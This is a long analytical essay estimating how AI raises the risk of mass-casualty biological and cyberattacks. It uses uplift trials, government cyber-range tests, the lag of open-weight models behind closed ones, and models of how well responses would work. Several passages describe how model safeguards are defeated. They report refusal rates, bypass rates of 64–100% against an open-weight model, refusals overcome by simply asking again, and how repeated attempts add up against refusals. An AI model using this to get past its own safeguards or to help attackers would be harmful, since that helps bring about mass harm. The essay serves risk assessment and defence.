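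If AI raised the number of capable people to 981,000, as in one of GovAI's scenarios, a single quiet year would lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.23, as much as eleven quiet years do now. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can collect that evidence until the capability has spread.

### Skill and the wish to kill

Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. They usually want attention for a cause, and a bomb or a shooting gets it with far less work. A contagious disease would also kill people they regard as their own. GovAI notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and that COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

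Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the ability to release a plague and the desire to do it may be negatively correlated. A person with the ability probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a great deal to lose. AI could break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the ability of a trained virologist.

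By contrast, GovAI estimates that PhDs are ten times *more* likely to try than other graduates. I think the earlier estimate mostly measures the desire to attack, while GovAI's mostly measures actual attempts, which also depend on whether the person expects to succeed.

Suppose one science graduate in a million wants to cause an epidemic in a given year, and 3% of those consider it worth a month's work. The attempt rate is then 0.03 per million, which matches GovAI's figure. If AI made the project look feasible enough for 30% of them to start, the rate would rise to 0.3 per million, even if no more graduates wanted to cause an epidemic. In GovAI's own scenario, the rate for graduates only doubles, to 0.06 per million.

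Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. Torres knows of no notable group that has combined the two. A catastrophe at the threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, is easier to want because an attacker can hope to survive it. Aum Shinrikyo expected a world war that its own followers would live through, and in 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people by Amodei's count. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who hoped to bring down industrial society, sent bombs through the post and evaded capture for nearly 20 years, which shows that one person sometimes combines skill, patience and hostility to civilisation.

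Torres also expects climate change and the loss of species to strengthen apocalyptic and radical environmental movements. Torres gives no rate for this, but terrorist attacks have risen sharply before. GovAI cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. A widely reported biological attack could inspire imitators in the same way, so an average over quiet decades may be a poor guide to the years after a first attempt.

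Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may simply not use the capability. The work takes months, the attacker might catch the disease, and an epidemic does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He replies that this is flimsy protection because motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk once the chances add up "across millions of people and a few years of time".

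The chance that anyone would try depends on the rate of attempts. Ten million capable people over five years make 50 million person-years. At 0.03 attempts per million person-years, the expected number of attempts is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 78%. At the rate of 0.001 per million in GovAI's appendix, that chance is 5%.

### Groups and states

A rate per million people makes little sense for organisations, so an estimator has to count groups and states directly. Hadshar identifies one strong case since 1970, which suggests about 0.02 groups per year with both the organisation and the will. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the 95% range is wide, from about 0.0005 to 0.1.

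Groups have more people and money than lone attackers, but also more members who could expose them. In research that GovAI cites, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and arrest, compared with 370 for groups. In the weapons database, individuals obtained what they sought in 26% of cases and everyone else in 48%. For biological agents alone, the rates were nearly equal, at 21% for individuals and 20% for everyone else.

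States have far greater capability and much more to lose. Torres argues that states and political terrorists generally value their own survival and want to change the world rather than destroy it. Deterrence can therefore work on them, because a government that expects others to identify it and retaliate has a strong reason not to attack. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a cult that welcomes Armageddon or a loner who plans to die, and it is less effective against a state that believes it can hide its role.

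Deterrence does not protect against miscalculation. Torres gives the example of a state that wants to use nuclear weapons to gain power and has to guess how many it can use without causing a nuclear winter. A state could misjudge a contagious weapon in the same way and cause a catastrophe it did not intend.

Few states are capable of a large attack, but a modest rate of attempts by each can match the whole risk from individuals. If ten states each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of attempting one, they would make 0.01 attempts per year in total, about the same as GovAI's baseline for all lone attackers. Fifty years without an attempt by any of the ten would still leave a 95% upper bound of 0.6% a year for each state, or 6% a year for all of them together. This bound assumes that the states decide independently, but a major war could change the incentives for several at once.

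Cyberattacks need a separate count because many of them have aims other than mass harm. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage. A spy who wants to stay unnoticed inside a network is not attempting mass harm, so a rate based on all intrusions would be far too high.

### Attackers who adapt

Using reference classes means treating attacks as though they had a natural frequency, like storms. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council objected to this approach when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment, for which the department had asked experts to estimate the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. The committee argued that terrorists watch the defences and choose accordingly, so these probabilities should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also believed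 that every assumption and parameter would change after a first attack. If so, the gamma formula, which only doubles the estimate after one attempt, would no longer apply.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticises a formula similar to the four-factor one, partly because multiplying the factors ignores correlations between them. Suppose attackers make an average of one attempt per decade, and an attempt has a 20% chance of becoming a large attack in years when defences are weak and a 2% chance when they are strong. If half of all years are weak and attackers choose their moment at random, the expected rate is 0.011 large attacks per year. If they make the same average number of attempts but wait for weak years, it is 0.02.

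Estimates can also change what attackers do. Brown and Cox (2011) give the example of a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking (*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). If the attacker avoids the top two because they expect them to be well defended, and the bottom two because they expect them to fail, then the two attacks ranked most likely don't happen.

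Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people. A defender who expects B and protects only against B saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, light protection against both plans saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend working with a set of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad.

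DHS accepted most of the committee's conclusions but complained in its detailed response that the criticism came "very close to a rejection" of probabilistic analysis for terrorism. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the method in a 2010 article, reprinted in Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt's *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, arguing that every probability, whether of an attack or a natural hazard, depends on what the assessor currently knows. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also found it sound in principle to break risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences.

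Both sides are right, but about different uses of the estimate. One can give a probability for an attack next year, as Ezell and colleagues argue, if it allows for how attackers might respond to the defences expected to be in place. But the same number can mislead a government that is choosing between defences, as Brown and Cox argue, because each choice would change the probability. Their objection is strongest for states and organised groups, which can study their opponents and wait, and weaker for an impulsive loner.

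Estimating the effect of a new safeguard therefore means re-estimating r with the safeguard in place. If it blocks half of all attempts but 40% of the blocked attackers find another route, attempts fall by 30%. The safeguard may also prevent more attempts than it blocks, because, as Brown and Cox point out, credible information about countermeasures can deter attackers before they start.

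## Estimating how far AI enlarges the number who could succeed

AI can raise N, the number of capable actors, by giving more people the skills for a large attack. It can also raise s, the escalation probability, by helping people who could already have attempted one. Both effects are forms of uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using AI rather than other available tools. Many tests provide evidence about uplift, but their results are scores and success rates, and converting those into a number of people requires several more assumptions.

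### From a test result to a number of people

GovAI works through the conversion for lone biological attackers. It groups people who could afford the equipment by education and estimates what share of each group could make a known virus in a working laboratory. It then supposes that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the whole laboratory process within three months.

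| Group | People | Could succeed in a laboratory now | Could succeed if AI passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, or 30,000 | 40%, or 60,000 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, or 200,000 | 11%, or 2.2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, or 200,000 | 1%, or 2 million |
| Total | about 220 million | 430,000 | about 4.3 million |

A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, get past suppliers' checks and avoid the police. Accounting for these obstacles reduces the totals to the GovAI figures given earlier, 89,000 capable people today (90% range 23,000 to 405,000) and 981,000 in the AI scenario (206,000 to 4.9 million). The two ranges overlap.

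In this scenario AI also helps to plan the attack, but GovAI's summary table does not change the share of people whom the obstacles would stop. Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from laboratory skill. About half of the growth comes from the 10 points that the trial would measure, and almost all the rest comes from a judgement about people without a science degree, whom the trial would not include.

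A graduate's 1% chance of success belongs in either N or s, not both. Counting 200,000 capable graduates gives the same hazard rate as counting all 20 million and multiplying s by 1%. If AI raises the chance from 1% to 11% and the estimator applies that change to both factors, the estimated hazard rate rises 121-fold instead of elevenfold.

### What benchmarks and trials can measure

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers on its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. A high score shows that a model contains useful knowledge, but not that a beginner would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one. Low scores used to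 be reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions can't help anyone much, but the best models now score too high for that reassurance.

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

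Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

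The partial results look better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, though it uses far more of the data.

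The same statistical model gives an estimate of only 1.32 for AI's effect on completing all three core tasks, probably because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others. Cubing 1.42 for a chain of three tasks would therefore wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples success.

Applying a factor of 1.42 to everyone in GovAI's table except the PhDs raises the number who could succeed in a laboratory from 430,000 to about 600,000, an increase of 39%. The low end of the interval gives a 24% fall, and the high end gives a 151% rise. GovAI's scenario is a tenfold rise, so mid-2025 models were probably well short of it.

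That calculation applies the trial's ratio to GovAI's 1%. In the trial, multiplying 6.6% by 1.42 adds 2.8 percentage points, and adding the same 2.8 points to GovAI's 1% would nearly quadruple the number of capable graduates. The ratio seems the better choice, because the trial supplied a laboratory, materials and simplified tasks, which raised the success rate of both groups.

Several features of the trial may have hidden some of AI's benefit. Participants couldn't study at home and had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences, an error newer specialised tools make less often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that beginners needed to watch someone do the work.

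The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials, combine the steps into one project, or work in secret. Researchers cannot ethically test whether people would succeed outside the laboratory, so that part of the estimate will remain a judgement based on past plots and tests of the separate obstacles.

The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants in the final week, in August 2025. The multiplier for the models of December 2026 also has to be a judgement, based partly on developers' own reports. GovAI notes that in 2025 several companies warned that their models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold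 if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for stronger safeguards, but an estimator needs a probability and has to supply one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that current models would pass GovAI's test, and a 70% chance that they have raised N by only 40%, from 89,000 to about 125,000. The mean of N is then about 380,000, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the less likely case. The mean is again the figure to use for next year's risk.

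### Why a few months matter

Success also depends on how long an attacker persists. GovAI estimates the share of lone attackers who would continue for a given number of months. It bases this estimate on a small set of past plots, some of which involved bombs rather than biological weapons, and on the same survey that informed its attempt rates.

| Months of effort | Share who would persist, survey | Share who would persist, past plots |
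|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 35% | 46–58% |
| 6 | about 15% | 37–64% |
| 12 | about 5% | 5–45% |
| 24 | about 1% | 5–25% |

Suppose that 1,000 would-be attackers would all succeed if they worked for long enough. On the survey's figures, 10 of them would finish if the work took two years. Cutting it to one year would add 40 people, cutting it to six months another 100, and cutting it to three months another 200. AI therefore adds the largest number of capable actors when it shortens the work to a few months, even if it teaches them nothing they couldn't have learned eventually.

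The effect is less certain when estimated from the past plots. Cutting a year's work to three months might barely change the number of people who finish, or might multiply it by almost twelve.

The trial's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work, so it provides little evidence about people who would persevere for longer. AI saved six days in growing cells, which could matter if it saved similar time throughout a longer project, but Hong and colleagues found no significant saving on the other tasks.

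GovAI's laboratory success rates already account for perseverance, so multiplying them by these percentages would count it twice. More people may also start a project if it is shorter, but that effect belongs in the attempt rate r.

### Cyberattacks that a model carries out alone

A biological attacker has to do physical work, but in a cyberattack the model can do almost everything itself. Testing a model alone is therefore better evidence of what an unskilled attacker could achieve in a cyberattack than in a biological one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs such tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

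By December two OpenAI models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its runs typically took longer than five hours. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

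Twelve successes in twelve runs would be less than 5% likely if the true success rate were below about 78%. That bound applies only under the test's conditions, which favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection running, but no person or AI system to respond to alarms. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, and some built-in Windows protections were off. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

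AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but Zorz reports that AISI thinks a person steering the model could improve the results. Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but on none in the most difficult category.

The absence of defenders probably matters most. Suppose defenders would catch and remove an intruder after ten hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. The probability of staying in for t hours would then be exp(−t/10), which is 1.4% for an attack that takes 42.6 hours and 21% for one that takes 15.4 hours. Both models succeeded every time in AISI's test, but against these defenders the faster one would succeed fifteen times as often. (Real defenders might also notice a fast attack sooner,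 which would reduce the advantage.) A test without defenders can therefore miss a large change in s.

Once a model can carry out an entire attack, the number of capable actors depends less on skill than on how many people can get such a model without working safeguards. But taking over one company's network is far from a large attack, and the Zero Energy test does not show whether a model could take over the networks of many essential services at once.

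### How long the strongest abilities stay restricted

The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It gives access only through a service it controls, so it can refuse requests, look for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can then remove the safeguards, and that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor or withdraw the model.

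Open-weight models reach the same abilities later than closed models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the delay at six to seven months for cyber abilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of four months as of May.

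In July AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large advances that closed ones had made that spring, but they soon did. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that a model whose weights came out in November matched a closed one from June, and that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held". GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, so a delay of six to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent in March or April 2027.

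A delay moves the whole curve of N to the right. Let N(t) be the number of people who would be capable at time t if everyone could use the best models freely. If they have to wait d months for an open-weight version, the number is N(t − d) instead. When N doubles every T months, the delay multiplies it by

2^(−d/T)

A 6.5-month delay makes N 31% lower on any given date than it would otherwise be if N doubles every year, and 53% lower if it doubles every six months. N still reaches every level it would have reached without the delay, but 6.5 months later.

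This assumes that nobody can misuse the closed model in the meantime, which depends on its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that succeed has fallen from 41% to 8.5%, but the share of attackers who succeed could be very different. An attacker who needs only one answer and makes ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, has a 59% chance of getting it. An attacker who needs five answers in a row, and has to stop after a single refusal, has a chance of about four in a million.

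Repeating a refused request sometimes works. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got round the refusals by asking again a few times. The developer of a closed model has more ways to respond to a persistent user. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

The safeguards on open-weight models seem to be much weaker. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, but the non-profit SaferAI found something similar. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,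 it didn’t*.

GovAI's figures can illustrate the combined effect of the delay and the safeguards. Suppose a closed model passes GovAI's test and could add 892,000 capable people to the existing 89,000, and that its safeguards stop a fixed share of the newcomers until an equally capable open-weight model appears, after which they stop nobody. The table gives the average N over the first year.

| Share of newcomers whom the safeguards stop | Open-weight equivalent after 6.5 months | Open-weight equivalent after 12 months |
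|---|---|---|
| 0% | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| 90% | 546,000 | 178,000 |
| 100% | 498,000 | 89,000 |

With the shorter delay, improving the safeguards from 90% to 100% lowers the average by only 9%. Keeping them at 90% and extending the delay to a year lowers it by two-thirds. In the second year N is 981,000 in every case, whatever the closed model refuses. The delay used here comes from cybersecurity and could be different in biology. The calculation also assumes that everyone who wants the open-weight model can run it, though cost is unlikely to stop many people. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for closed models that performed about as well.

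Even a temporary restriction has some value. If AI would otherwise add 12,000 expected deaths a year, as in GovAI's scenario, safeguards that worked perfectly for 6.5 months would prevent about 6,500 of them. Defenders can also use the time. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted users, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available.

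## Modelling a response of unknown quality

The last of the four factors, q, is the chance that the response to a large attack fails. Nobody knows how good that response would be, and an estimate that assumes an average one can be far too high or far too low.

A response has four steps: defenders detect the attack, identify what it is, contain it and recover. In an epidemic, they notice unusual illness, identify the pathogen, reduce transmission, then treat the sick and rebuild. In a cyberattack, they notice the intrusion, work out how the attacker got in, isolate the affected systems and restore service.

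A failed step is rarely final. Doctors who miss the first cases of a new disease will probably notice later ones, but they will have lost time. It is therefore usually more realistic to treat the first three steps as delays, add them up and estimate how much the harm grows in the meantime. Multiplying the steps' chances of success would instead treat every failure as final. If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, all four would succeed 66% of the time, which would make q 34%. Recovery matters most for the institutional half of the definition, because it determines whether a breakdown is lasting.

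### Delay and exponential growth

An epidemic grows exponentially as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average and most people are still susceptible. If the harm doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by

2^(d/T)

With a doubling time of five days, a delay of 40 days allows eight doublings and makes the harm 256 times as large. Shortening the delay by five days halves the harm, whichever step is shortened.

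Suppose the delay is equally likely to be 20 days or 60 days. The shorter delay multiplies the harm by 16 and the longer one by 4,096, so the average multiple is 2,056. The average delay is 40 days, which gives a multiple of only 256, so an estimator who uses it understates the expected harm by a factor of eight.

Nearly all of the average multiple comes from the slow response. Speeding up the slow response by ten days lowers the average from 2,056 to 520, while speeding up the fast one by the same amount lowers it only to 2,050.

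Models of England's first COVID-19 wave show the same asymmetry. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated 48,600 deaths with the lockdown on its actual date, 25,600 if it had come a week earlier and 132,800 if it had come a week later. If a lockdown were equally likely to come a week early or a week late, the expected toll would be 79,200, 63% more than with the actual date, even though the average date is the same. The estimate for the late lockdown is very uncertain (95% credible interval 91,900 to 180,700). *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and finds that acting a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%.

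Some of the delay remains even if governments decide instantly. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that European cases at first doubled about every three days, and that new restrictions typically took nine days to show an effect. Cases could therefore grow eightfold before anyone could tell whether the restrictions were working. Governments that waited to see the result of each measure before adding another went through this delay every time. At that rate of growth, doubling the number of hospital beds postpones a shortage by only three days, so extra capacity is a weak substitute for acting quickly.

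A fast response must also be strong enough to stop the outbreak growing. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in terms of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Defenders must prevent at least a fraction 1 − 1/R of transmissions, which is a third if R is 1.5 and two-thirds if R is 3. Weaker measures only slow the growth. Each generation of infections that passes before defenders act multiplies the number of infections by R, so acting three generations late means facing 3.4 times as many infections if R is 1.5, and 27 times as many if R is 3.

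Chance adds to the uncertainty when an outbreak starts with only a few infections. Outbreaks that happen to grow slowly often die out, so the ones that survive tend to have grown quickly. *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (2009) shows that someone who knows when a disease arrived and assumes smooth growth since then will probably underestimate the outbreak's current size, and may plan measures that are too small and too late.

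Exponential growth eventually stops, because people become immune, die or start avoiding one another. The formula therefore works best for the early weeks and exaggerates the harm from very long delays.

Harm from a cyberattack may grow differently. Malicious software can spread within hours, after which the damage might grow roughly in proportion to the length of the outage. In that case, the average outage length is enough to estimate the average damage, and an outage equally likely to last 20 or 60 days does the same damage on average as one lasting 40. The average is a poor guide if damage jumps once an outage passes a certain length. For example, if a city's essential supplies last 50 days, a 40-day outage won't exhaust them, but an outage equally likely to last 20 or 60 days has a 50% chance of doing so.

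### Uncertainty can raise or lower the chance of crossing a threshold

The civilisation-scale threshold is a breaking point of this kind. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people if defenders stopped it at once, and deaths would double every 5 days until they did. If growth never slowed, the toll would reach the threshold of 800 million after about 81 days. A delay of exactly 60 days stays below the threshold, but a delay equally likely to be 20 or 100 days, which also averages 60, crosses it half the time. When the average delay is 100 days, uncertainty lowers the probability of crossing the threshold instead of raising it. A delay of exactly 100 days always crosses it, while one equally likely to be 60 or 140 days does so only half the time.

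A smoother version treats the logarithm of the death toll as normally distributed. Deaths then vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, which suits a process in which delays multiply harm. With base-10 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 means that a typical error is a factor of ten. If the median is one million deaths, the threshold of 800 million is 2.9 powers of ten above it. Dividing 2.9 by the standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations from the median to the threshold, and a normal table then gives the chance of exceeding the threshold.

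| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | 90% range if the median is 1 million deaths | Chance of at least 800 million deaths, median 1 million | Chance of at least 800 million deaths, median 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150,000 to 6.6 million | 3 in a billion | 79% |
| 1.0 | 23,000 to 44 million | 0.2% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 3,400 to 290 million | 2.6% | 60% |

With a median of one million deaths, tripling the standard deviation raises the chance of crossing the threshold nearly ten-million-fold. With a median of 2 billion, which is already past the threshold, the same change *lowers* the chance from 79% to 60%. As the standard deviation grows, both probabilities move towards 50%. (At the upper end the distribution includes tolls larger than the world's population, but these count as crossings in any case.)

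Knowing very little about the response can therefore raise or lower q, depending on whether the central case falls short of the threshold. For most attacks it probably does, so greater uncertainty means greater risk. Even the engineered pandemic in NTI's exercise killed less than a tenth of the required number.

The figure of 3 in a billion is also unreliable. If there is a 1% chance that the right standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the overall probability is at least 1% of 2.6%, or about 1 in 4,000. This is some 80,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the model. A power-law tail, in which very large events are more common than in a lognormal distribution, could raise the probability further.

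### Several attacks on the same response

The spread in the table could have two causes. Some attacks may be easy to contain and others not, or attacks may be alike and nobody knows whether the response works. The cause makes no difference to the estimate for a single attack, but it matters a great deal when there are several.

Suppose ten large attacks each have a 10% chance of overwhelming the response. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one unknown fact determines all ten outcomes, such as whether governments can keep essential workers healthy during a severe epidemic, then either every response fails or none does, and the chance of at least one failure is 10%. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases.

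Most real cases lie in between. If q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10% and the chance of at least one failure in ten attacks is 49%.

Correlation between failures matters less when large attacks are rare. In the earlier invented example, the expected number of large attacks over 25 years was 0.25. With an average q of 10%, the chance of a civilisation-scale outcome is 2.5% if failures are independent and 2.2% if a single fact determines whether every response fails. An estimator can therefore use the average q for the next few decades unless large attacks become common.

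AI could change whether attempts at a cyberattack succeed or fail together. Lohn (2025) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that mass attacks by worms and networks of hijacked computers typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they try the same technique on the same defences. AI agents might vary their methods enough to make the attempts independent, so that ten thousand attacks would test a defence ten thousand times instead of once.

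Lohn's calculations suggest that layered defences could cope with this. If each of n layers fails independently with probability p, an attack gets through all of them with probability p^n. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five independent attacks gets through is about 0.1%. Keeping the chance that low against a million attacks, 200,000 times as many, takes only 25 such layers.

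Dependence between layers has the opposite effect to dependence between attacks. Four layers that each fail in 10% of attacks will all fail together in one attack in 10,000 if they are independent, but in one in ten if the same flaw causes every failure. *Defense in Depth* (2019) notes that defences which share useful features are weaker in combination than multiplying their failure probabilities implies. In nuclear power plants, common causes such as a design flaw or faulty maintenance disable more backup systems than independent faults do. A country's layers of defence can also fail together if they all rely on the same power grid or the same few officials. Multiplying several small failure probabilities therefore probably gives too low an estimate of q.

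### Learning after the first attack

Surviving an attack changes q by providing evidence about how good the response already was and by prompting people to improve it.

Surviving one attack is usually weak evidence that q is low. If q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, surviving one attack lowers its average only from 10% to 9.1%, and surviving nine lowers it to 3.5%. In the extreme case, a single fact determines the outcome of every attack, so q is either 0 or 1, and surviving one attack shows that it is 0.

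Improvement can have a larger effect. Suppose q starts at 10% and each survived attack leads to reforms that halve it. The chance of at least one failure in ten attacks is then 19%, compared with 65% if q stays at 10%. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the first attack, which happens before any of these reforms. Only preparation before any attack, through exercises or lessons from natural disasters, can reduce that part. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* holds the danger constant and explicitly ignores the effects of near misses.

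Attackers also learn from their attempts. Lohn models attackers who keep trying until they break a defence and can then get past it every time. Each attempt carries some chance of detection, after which the defenders repair everything and the attacker has to start again. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 such attackers gets through is just under 5%. If the chance of detection falls to 4%, the same formula gives 59%. The result for attackers who learn therefore depends very heavily on the detection rate, which few organisations could state to the nearest percentage point.

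Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that failed attacks also help defenders, who can share warnings and disrupt the attackers' equipment. AI agents would not get discouraged as people do, so defenders might have many more failures to learn from. But if AI shortens the time between planning and attack, defenders will have less time to apply those lessons.

### Overload when attacks coincide

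Defenders need time between attacks to learn. If attacks overlap, defenders face the second while still busy with the first. Contreras and colleagues point out that regions can share hospital beds only when they don't all need them at once, and that limiting travel can help by making epidemic waves arrive at different times.

Suppose a response occupies the world's specialists for six months, and that q is 1% if they are free when an attack begins and 20% if they are busy. If large attacks begin independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that another began in the previous six months is 1 − exp(−0.5λ).

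| Large attacks per year | Chance that responders are busy | Average q | Civilisation-scale attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 63% | 13% | 0.26 |

Twenty times as many attacks produce 135 times as many catastrophes. The four-factor formula still holds in each row, but anyone who measured q when attacks were rare and kept it fixed as N grew would miss most of the increase. The overlap would be worse than in these figures if attackers deliberately struck together.

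Overlap matters less when one remedy works against several attacks. A software patch that blocks one intruder also blocks others who rely on the same flaw, an effect that Lohn's model leaves out. Overload is more serious in epidemics, where each patient needs separate care and different pathogens may need different vaccines.

### How the balance shifts with investment

AI adds to the resources of both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of searches for software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

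The software case is the more relevant one. Suppose a system has V flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (V − D)/V

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, but a defender who searches enough leaves nothing to exploit.

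Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that AI tools that find software flaws automatically might help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. The attackers' advantage could be brief or absent if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The simple model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they do, the defender has to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

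The result also depends on the defender fixing every flaw it finds. Suppose it fixes only half.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

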